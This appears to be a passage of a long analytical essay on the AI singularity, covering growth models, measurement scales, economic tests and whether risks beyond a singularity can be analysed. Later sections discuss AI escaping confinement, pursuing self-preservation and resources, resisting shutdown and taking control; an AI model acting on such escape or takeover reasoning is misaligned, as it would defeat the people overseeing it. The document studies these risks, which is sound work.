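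Von Foerster probably didn't believe the population would become infinite either. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to restrain it. But a blow-up model can go wrong long before its forecasts become absurd. Von Foerster's formula began to fail more than thirty years before the date it gave for infinity, when its numbers were still believable.

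Bostrom applied the same kind of growth to AI in *Superintelligence*. He defined the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the design effort put into improving it, divided by how hard the system is to improve. If AI supplies more of that effort as it gets more intelligent, and stays easy to improve, growth reinforces itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad gives the figures from one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad objects mainly to the assumption that such growth would last, and he cites the population forecast as a warning.

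### Felten, Christiano and the missing infinity

The computer scientist Ed Felten rejected the literal mathematical reading of "singularity" in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He knew of no theoretical basis for expecting the growth rate of machine intelligence to become infinite. He wrote that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially, and that even faster-than-exponential growth need not produce a singularity.

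A log A shows that Felten was right about the last point, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed the historical point in a comment under the post. He wrote that the world economy had grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods almost every measure of human output had grown faster than exponentially. The population's growth rate, for instance, rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and then to 1%. He added that this fits the simplest economic models of growth, in which a larger economy produces more of the ideas that make it grow.

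Christiano has the stronger argument about history, and he supplies some of the theory that Felten found missing. But he doesn't defend a literal infinity. He expected resource limits to stop growth rates from rising forever, and progress to slow down even before that. He wanted to know whether there was still room for growth of 10% or 100% a year, which he thought most people would count as a singularity.

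In his next post for Princeton CITP, Felten pointed out that exponentially better hardware and algorithms had brought only linear gains in computer chess. If designing machines is similar, intelligence might grow at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, or roughly as t log t, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible but said that nobody could know for sure. He and Christiano agreed that intelligence would not become infinite, but they disagreed about f(A).

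Most people who build blow-up models don't take the infinity literally either. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite in reality. An exponential can describe the early growth of something that later levels off, and he thinks a blow-up curve can be useful in the same way. It may fit better than an exponential across a huge range of capability, though only for a short time. By the date when the curve reaches infinity, something missing from the model must have become dominant.

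### Every round takes time

Limits on resources or intelligence could stop a blow-up, but so could a simpler factor, the time it takes to build each new AI system. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, feedback is continuous, so each tiny improvement speeds up growth at once. In practice, an AI system helps design its successor, which cannot contribute until it is built.

Suppose that each round takes a year and adds A² to A, which is the r = 2 rule in yearly steps. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. The continuous version becomes infinite after one year, but the stepped version stays finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds can finish by then and each adds a finite amount.

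The generation time, which is the time one round takes, is therefore crucial. Ord proves that A blows up if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds finish by some date;
- A grows beyond every limit as the rounds continue.

Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition because they add up to one year. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so they don't meet it.

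However large the improvements are, they cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord shows this with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it reaches 2,048 after three generations. After the fourth, just over two years in, it has 620 digits, but it will never blow up. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and only adds 1/n to A. Here A does blow up, after about a century, although it has risen by only about 415 after 99 years.

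The idea of generations that shorten towards zero is old. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined artificial computer scientists who would help make computers cheaper, which would make more of these scientists affordable. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose computers double in speed after two years, and AI systems running on them do all the work of designing the next ones. Those systems now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

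Solomonoff's own equations included spending on computers. He assumed that the price of computing would halve every four years if the research community stayed the same size. He also assumed that people spent enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines with the research capacity of that whole community. In this model, the number of researchers became infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.51 years. Any constant rate of spending, however small, eventually led to infinity.

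A minimum generation time prevents a blow-up at any point. Suppose that no doubling in the four-year series can take less than a week. The first seven doublings go as before and take just under four years. Each later doubling takes a week, so at the four-year mark, where the blow-up would have been, computers are 256 times as fast as at the start. In the fifth year their speed doubles another 52 times, which multiplies it by more than four quadrillion if nothing else limits it.

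Ord thinks some minimum time per generation is very likely. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, and a better method for a model's main training run could take months. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects that loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. In the outcome he finds plausible, capability grows exponentially at a human pace, then faster than exponentially while AI shortens the generations. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off.

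### The choice of scale

All of this treats A as a number without saying where the number comes from, yet the same progress can look linear on one measure and exponential on another. In chess, Elo ratings are set so that a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% against them. The best programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for decades, which looks linear. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. On that measure the same programs improved exponentially, because gaining 50 points a year raises their odds against a fixed opponent by about a third every year, and tenfold every eight years.

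Felten defended Elo as the natural scale in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Chess officials had adopted it long before debates about AI, and the US Chess Federation groups players into 200-point classes. This is a good reason to use Elo for ranking people, but a weaker reason to think it tracks whatever makes one machine better than another at designing machines. A reader, Sami Liedes, objected that we can only rank players, so any numbers we attach to them are arbitrary. Felten accepted that this was arguably true of chess, but he thought many other tasks had a natural measure, such as the share of images a system gets wrong.

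General measures of AI have the same problem. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, and this "time horizon" has grown exponentially or faster. The research group Epoch AI combines many test scores into an index, which has risen in a nearly straight line. A forum essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that, but it is hard to say which scale is right.

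So whether AI progress is linear, exponential or faster depends partly on the choice of measure. Whether it blows up depends less on that choice, because if A passes every finite value by some date, so does its logarithm. In the r = 2 example, the natural logarithm of A is 2.3 after 0.9 years and 4.6 after 0.99 years, but rises without limit before the year is over.

The blow-up disappears when the same improvement is measured on a scale with a maximum. Suppose that A is the number of tasks a system attempts for each mistake it makes, and that A follows the r = 2 curve. The share of tasks it gets right is 1 − 1/A, which equals t, the time in years. This share rises in a straight line, from 0% at the start to 50% after half a year, 90% after 0.9 years and 100% after one year. A blows up at the end of the year only because the system stops making mistakes.

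Ord compares such cases to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came only from the coordinates he had used, whereas no change of coordinates could remove the one at the centre. METR's time horizon may produce the same kind of false infinity. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still learn less efficiently than a person or lack creativity.

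### From a blow-up to a historical break

An exact mathematical meaning makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people who argue about whether AI will blow up can check whether they disagree about f(A), how short a generation can become, or what A measures. It also identifies quantities that outsiders can ask about, which the phrase "radical discontinuity" does not. For example, Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

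But nobody could confirm a blow-up in advance. Ord's conditions apply to the whole course of growth, including future growth, so measurements over a limited period can't show whether the conditions hold. Strong feedback today is some evidence for a blow-up, but a minimum generation time could still prevent one. Near the borderline, tiny differences in the feedback determine whether a blow-up happens, and measurements of AI are rough.

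The larger problem is that a historical break doesn't require growth to become infinite. When Solomonoff considered the effects on society, he set infinity aside as "a bit high" and assumed a scientific community a hundred times as large as the existing one. He listed the main advances of the previous hundred years, from relativity and aeroplanes to fusion bombs and digital computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year. Ord makes a similar point. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade's progress, along with many of the dangers of an explosion.

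A blow-up can also occur without a historical break. If a letter-sorting machine stopped making mistakes altogether, the number of letters it sorted per mistake would go to infinity, but the post would arrive as usual. To infer a historical break from a blow-up, someone has to say what A measures and how people's lives would change as it rose, and the equations don't contain that information.

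## Could measurements show that a discontinuity has happened?

Testing whether a discontinuity has happened requires choosing a quantity and deciding how far it must depart from its past. Some researchers look for jumps from trend in the performance of particular technologies. Others look for a large and lasting rise in the economy's growth rate, which would indicate a historical break.

### Jumps measured in years

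AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. In its worked example, a measure of a technology is at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100.

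The size of a jump depends on the curve that researchers draw through the earlier data. Suppose the measure in the example had risen from 400 to 600 over the previous century. A straight line through those points rises 2 units a year and gives a jump of 95 years. An exponential grows by about 0.4% a year and reaches 800 after another 71 years, so the jump is only 66 years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers chose the curve by judgement and usually tried only straight lines and exponentials. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

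They collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and found usable data for 38 trends. Twenty of these trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Of the 88 such jumps, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events spread over the whole history of technology.

About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, that share is more like an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. They found no jump of even ten years' progress in the two AI trends they studied. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition when AlexNet, an influential neural network, won a competition in 2012, but they had only two earlier years for comparison.

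The same advance can be a huge jump on one measure and barely noticeable on another:

| Advance | First measure | Jump | Second measure | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years | Energy per unit of cost | No clear progress |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years | Bandwidth times distance | Under 10 years |
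| Eiffel Tower | Tallest structure ever built | About 10,000 years | Tallest structure then standing | 54 years |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size, against an exponential trend | About 400 years | Ship size, against a hyperbolic trend | 11 or 13 years |

The last row matters for the singularity because a hyperbolic trend, which heads toward infinity at a finite date, already predicts ever larger gains. Someone who expects hyperbolic growth will therefore find fewer jumps in the same data than someone who expects exponential growth.

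The method also misses changes in the rate of progress. After the invention of printing, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. That change may have mattered more than any single jump, but after two fast results in a row, the researchers usually start a new, steeper trend and measure later results against it. The method could miss an intelligence explosion in the same way. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concedes that an explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, although the effect on people living through it might be much the same.

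AI Impacts found no convincing reason to expect AGI to bring a large jump, but left the question open. One argument for a jump is that AGI would be the first of its kind. The first item of any kind raises the count of such items from zero to one, which amounts to infinitely many years of progress on that measure, so AI Impacts excluded such cases. It argued that an important new ability would also change some older, broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. This is a good reason to look for a discontinuity in economic data.

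### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In 2018, Christiano proposed an economic test that defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, doubling takes 23 years. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would therefore be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen.

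Christiano's test is clear enough to apply to the past. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* examined whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other around the beginning of farming, but the estimates for those periods are very rough. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify, so a change can transform human life and still count as slow under the test.

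The forum essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on the economy until just before it took over. Economic output would then jump even though the technology had improved gradually. A reader replied under the essay that this depends on how fast AI's output grows. Suppose that AI can replace people perfectly, that people produce 100 units a year, and that AI's output triples every year, from 1.2 to 3.7, 11, 33, 100 and then 300. Total output rises from 101 to 200 in four years, then to 400 in the fifth. If human output grows by even half a per cent a year, total output finishes doubling over four years before it starts to double in one.

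If AI's output instead grows tenfold a year, the total rises only from 100 to 112.5 in four years, then doubles to 225 in the fifth. The threshold is therefore growth of about threefold a year. The objection is still a valid warning that "slow" describes output, not technology, but the reply shows that the two diverge only when AI's output grows very quickly.

World output has a more serious weakness as a warning sign. Some people fear that AI systems could take control before they do most of the world's work. Growth might then never leave its normal range, and the test would give no warning until it was too late.

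### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) looks for signs that could appear earlier. He starts by observing that rapid progress in computing need not speed up the economy, because people "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The effect of computing on growth depends on how easily information can replace these inputs.

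Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which says how strongly buyers switch from one input to another as their relative prices change. Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and capital, and he treats capital as information technology that keeps improving. In the model,

growth of output = α × (growth of capital's quality + growth of capital's quantity) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

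where α is capital's share of income. If the elasticity is below one, then as computers get cheaper, people spend a shrinking share of their money on them. α falls towards zero, and slow-growing labour holds the economy back. If the elasticity is above one, α rises towards one. Output then depends almost entirely on capital, and the economy makes that capital out of its own output, so growth accelerates. When Nordhaus simulated an elasticity of 1.25 with capital improving by 10% a year, growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years.

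In the limit, the growth rate in this model grows exponentially. Output eventually exceeds any exponential but stays finite at every date, as with A log A. A blow-up, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date, requires stronger feedback. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives one from a model in which capital and data each help produce more of the other.

Nordhaus counts the singularity as reached when economic growth passes 20% a year, which is almost exactly a doubling in four years. He derived six tests from the model and added one about consumers, then applied them to American data:

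| Quantity | What an approaching singularity would do | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shift it towards goods whose prices fall fastest | A slight shift the other way | Negative |
| Productivity growth | Speed it up | 1.3% a year on average since 1949, drifting down | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Raise it towards 100% | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
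| Price of capital relative to wages | Make it fall ever faster | Down 1.4% a year before 1990 but only 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| Capital relative to output | Raise it very fast | A slow fall | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Raise it towards 100% | Intellectual property up from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth | Speed it up | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Negative |

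Even the two positive results suggest that the singularity is many decades away. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, which would happen around 2100 if the trend since 2000 continued. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

Official statistics leave out many free online services, but the omission is too small to hide an acceleration. Nordhaus estimated the value of the time that Americans spend online for pleasure, and found that leaving it out would lower measured productivity growth by only about 0.04 percentage points a year. The extrapolations are much weaker evidence, because in the model, slow trends eventually speed up. A straight line drawn through the early part of such a curve will always put the singularity too late.

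### The economy in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now keeps a regularly updated version of these tests, *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows twelve American indicators, three of them from Nordhaus. In its update of 1 July 2026, the lab rated the evidence from two indicators as strong, four as mild and six as neutral. It found "no decisive evidence of transformation". Output and productivity were growing at about their usual rates. Real interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, and the lab's rating of the evidence from them had moved from neutral in an earlier version of the tracker to mild.

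The two strong ratings went to capital's share of income, and to software and research as a share of business assets. Both had kept rising as they had for years. The lab checks whether an indicator is unusually high compared with where it would be had it stayed near its 2010 level, so a steady rise counts as evidence. This test is reasonable for someone watching for Nordhaus's slow build-up, but neither indicator has jumped from its trend.

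Chance alone should also produce a few positive ratings. An indicator is rated at least mild if it reaches the top fifth of the lab's simulated range, so two or three of the twelve should qualify even if nothing has changed since 2010. Six qualified, which is more than chance would usually produce, but several of the six overlap, since three concern software or computers.

The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because it wasn't sure which way the ratio should move. Nordhaus expected it to rise, but the lab thinks it would eventually fall as each machine came to produce more. If economists disagree about the direction, the test can't count for or against a singularity until they settle the theory.

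Reports on American productivity are just as hard to interpret. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. But Fortune (2026) quoted a note by an economist at the research firm Capital Economics, who said AI was making "a large contribution" because technology companies were producing more with fewer staff. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* explains that a rise in productivity would not by itself show that AI was responsible, because companies that keep too many workers through a downturn and then let them go will produce more per hour without any new technology. This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from AI, but it comes nowhere near showing a discontinuity.

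### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad bases his criticism on the history of research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he says that any singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he criticizes, the general intelligence of artificial agents grows exponentially or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. But he doubts that growth would stay so fast for so long, and he gives five reasons.

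His first point is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Such growth would be very unusual, so its defenders must do more than show that it is possible.

His second is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by putting more people and money into research, because its productivity fell eighteenfold.

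The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Growth in Nordhaus's model slows for a similar reason when the elasticity is below one. The fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

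Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Felten saw steady gains in chess from exponentially more computation, and the same pattern holds in Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and he thinks few people would believe they have.

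The best reply to the second reason is that it leaves out who does the research. Thorstad's figures for chips imply that each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before, and that effort came from people, who were expensive. But suppose that AI did all the research, and that twice the computing power meant twice as much research effort. Each doubling would then provide 100% more effort when only 14% more was needed, so the next doubling would take a little over half as long. Ord makes this comparison with λ and β, and Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of the hypothesis already build falling research productivity into their models. His figures show that ideas get harder to find, but not that the difficulty grows faster than the supply of AI research would.

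The reply doesn't deal with bottlenecks, which could impose Ord's minimum generation time however many researchers there were.

Two of the other reasons have partial answers. The long history of rising growth rates that Christiano describes makes acceleration look less extraordinary, although it is little evidence that acceleration can last through many orders of magnitude. Thorstad also challenged defenders to name a plausible measure of performance that had consistently grown exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, subject to the doubts about scale.

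Defenders who accept the models still disagree about speed, partly because they measure from different starting points. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives about a 50% chance that AI will take less than three years to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to all of it. The chance falls to about 30% if the measure is going from 20% to 100% of AI research instead. The author expects AI to automate its own field first, so it would reach 20% of AI research some time before it reached 20% of all cognitive work.

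Thorstad concludes that the singularity hypothesis is probably false, and even thinks this "should be uncontroversial". But a claim without content couldn't be false, and his data on drug approvals and Nordhaus's wage data count against sustained acceleration only because the hypothesis predicts something else. This version of the singularity is therefore not empty. The same evidence has little bearing on Vinge's prediction horizon, which a single superhuman mind could create without any acceleration.

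### Steady progress and a wave of proofs

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests five tests that go beyond economics. Each would show whether AI is still developing like an ordinary technology or has become something else:

- whether simple models still predict how well AI systems will perform, or fail abruptly in many fields;
- whether AI systems substantially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight;
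- whether audits and incident reports keep reducing harm, or harm grows faster than oversight;
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress;
- whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, or find themselves overwhelmed within months.

These are sensible things to watch, but Makrehchi gives no numbers for the first four, so two people could disagree about the same year. Makrehchi also says history contains no true singularities, because societies eventually absorbed even writing, the Black Death and nuclear weapons. By that standard, nobody could recognise a singularity for decades, since institutions might still catch up.

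Evidence on the second test comes from Google DeepMind. The company said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so Makrehchi's condition of no human oversight was far from met.

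Seven weeks later, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

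The two statements can both be true. Moore's law held steady for more than forty years while the research effort behind it grew eighteenfold. If AI research is also getting harder, DeepMind's index may be staying on its old course only because AI is helping. In that case, a steady index is weak evidence against recursive self-improvement. To measure AI's contribution, DeepMind would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI.

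Argon's high score doesn't show that a discontinuity has happened either, because one point above a trend may be noise. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the model at 166 on an outside index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind the leaders. Google had moved closer to its rivals but had not pulled ahead of them.

Mathematics looks completely different over the same months. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a whole year was four. By AI Impacts' method, more than 34 years of progress came in half a year, a jump of over 33 years. AI Impacts would call that moderate, but it is enormous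 for a field that many able people had worked on for so long.

Counts like this can mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website tracking problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. In some cases, someone had solved the problem years before and nobody had noticed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* warns that mathematical results differ greatly in importance, and uses mathematicians' opinions to sort problems into tiers. Neither difficulty affects djbinder's count much, because it covers problems that papers mention often. Such problems are unlikely to have forgotten solutions, and frequent mention is a rough but fair sign of importance. AI also did not rely mainly on finding counterexamples to false conjectures, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with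 a quarter of human results over the past decade.

A smooth improvement in AI can produce this kind of jump. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step wrong 10% of the time will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If it errs on 1% of steps, it succeeds 37% of the time, and if it errs on 0.1%, it succeeds 90% of the time. The error rate falls steadily, by a factor of ten at each stage, but a mathematician using the system sees it go suddenly from useless to solving more than a third of the problems. Real systems can check their work and try again, so the numbers would differ, but the pattern is the same wherever a task needs many things to go right at once.

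The effect is stronger if many problems are about equally hard, because AI then solves none of them for years and most of them within months. Economic output, by contrast, combines millions of tasks of very different difficulty, many of which still depend on people, factories or permits, so a sudden change in one profession barely affects the total.

Whether 2026 showed a discontinuity therefore depends on the measure. Measures of mathematics jumped, DeepMind's index kept rising at its usual rate, and American economic growth had not changed by July. An index like DeepMind's would be a poor way to detect the next break of this kind, because it could keep rising at the same rate while another profession changed radically.

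## Can risks be analysed if the future beyond the singularity is unpredictable?

The prediction horizon causes more trouble for risk analysis than the other senses of discontinuity. If present models stop working at the singularity, nobody can say what could go wrong after it, how likely that is or how bad it would be, and an analyst needs all three. A ministry that expected a singularity in 2035 would have no basis for planning beyond 2034.

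Vinge accepted much of this. He wrote of "an opaque wall across the future" and could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the first superhuman mind appeared. But he also made claims about what lay behind the wall. He argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely confined, and compared it to a person imprisoned at home by jailers who think a million times more slowly. In a year the jailers would get through about half a minute's worth of thought, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually give them some "helpful advice" that set the prisoner free. He also counted human extinction among the possible results, and thought it might not be the scariest. He could not have known any of this if the future beyond the singularity were completely unpredictable.

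### Predicting the winner without the moves

The usual defence of such claims is an analogy with chess. Most people playing the world champion could be sure of losing without being able to say how.

Yudkowsky explained this most fully in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. As a chess program gets stronger, onlookers become less able to predict its next move and more confident that it will win. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had built it to.

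You can expect to lose to Deep Blue without being able to predict its moves, even though a game is only a series of moves. Yudkowsky explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your percentages, and does the same on every later turn. Your forecast of the next move is identical for both opponents, yet you expect to do far better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your confidence about the result comes from knowing how Deep Blue chooses its moves. You could not have derived it from your forecasts of single moves without calculating every continuation.

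So the objection fails in its simplest form, because people can know the result without knowing the steps that lead to it. Many people who fear superintelligence reason this way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, describes one such argument that does not depend on what the AI would actually do. It says that AI will pass the human level, and that people will then be unable to control it or bargain with it, because a much more intelligent being can predict and exploit less intelligent ones.

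### What chess has and the world may lack

The chess forecast is reliable because the player's goal is known, the rules are fixed and people can measure the gap in skill.

A superintelligence could have any of many goals, and it might not oppose humanity at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two camps that largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance. One predicts that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world. The other predicts that everyone will lose control of it, leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Both camps could be certain that a superintelligence would defeat anyone who opposed it, but they disagree about whether its builders could control it, which its superior ability doesn't determine.

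Yudkowsky's partial answer is that we may be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists several things that would help with almost any goal, including self-improvement, self-preservation and acquiring resources. This tells an analyst something, but "acquiring resources" covers everything from renting more computers to taking over the world's farmland, and the size of the harm depends on which of these the agent does.

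The rules of a game limit what a stronger player can do. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The real world has no list of legal moves. Defenders usually argue that this makes a superintelligence more dangerous, because it has more ways to win. It also makes the forecast less certain, because skill helps more in some situations than in others. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could only draw against a careful child. In pinball, AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks the ball is hitting. Greater intelligence can't overcome this, because nobody can measure the ball's position more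 finely. Chess rewards skill because it is more complicated than noughts and crosses but more predictable than pinball.

How much of war, business and politics resembles chess is a factual question, and people disagree about it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea, argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that forecasting world events does not resemble chess. They think trained teams with simple tools already achieve nearly all the accuracy possible. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that an observer could have said the same of professional pundits in 1980 and of the best individual forecasters in 2010, and been wrong both times. This is good evidence against putting the limit at today's level, but it doesn't show how much higher the limit is.

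A chess player rated 800 Elo points above an opponent should score about 99%, but that figure is based on the results of many games, and there are no such results for humanity against a superintelligence.

There is also some evidence that outcomes can be harder to predict than the technology that leads to them. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor found his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but his predictions about society mostly wrong in direction, as he conceded. In chess, by contrast, the result is easier to predict than the moves. The difference is probably that nobody was directing the social effects of chatbots, which come from millions of people reacting to them and to each other. The chess analogy applies only when a single strong player is pursuing a particular result.

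### "How exactly?"

Even a correct forecast of defeat would do little to help an official choose a safeguard, just as a chess player who knows only that they will lose to the champion doesn't know which piece to defend.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, criticise most writing on loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way of regaining it. They find the risk "mostly articulated in comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", meaning that writers reason from the nature of superintelligence rather than from evidence. These writers show that a catastrophe is conceivable, but not how an AI with the wrong goals would cause large-scale damage. Dubber and Lazar worry that readers will conclude that they can wait for clearer signs.

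They look instead at the surroundings in which an AI would act. An armed robot that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so they compare it to an industrial accident. Software needs neither and can copy itself. They can therefore give specific advice about their own scenario, a military hacking agent that escapes control. They recommend stopping such weapons from spreading, developing defences against them, and keeping essential services able to run without computers.

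Sceptics about extinction often ask how exactly AI would kill everyone, find a flaw in the method a defender suggests, and are then told that the particular method was never the point. Refuting one method may indeed change little. If there were ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65%, and ruling one out would lower it only to 61%. But if all ten require machines that can keep power stations running without people, and the chance of such machines is 10%, the total cannot be more than 10%, however many routes share that requirement. The only way to find out what the routes have in common is to describe some of them.

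Dubber and Lazar's criticism is less true than it was. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), describes growing research into what AI systems can do to undermine control, how often they do it and how this is changing. For example, researchers test whether systems copy themselves or resist being shut down. The evidence is still limited in some areas. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) traces how wars between smaller powers might lead to loss of control, but does not try to quantify these possible causes.

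### Capability and power

In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important property is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. Similarly, a chess champion with only a king and pawns might well lose to a decent club player with a full set of pieces. An AI that designs a better power station still needs land, steel, permits and people willing to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

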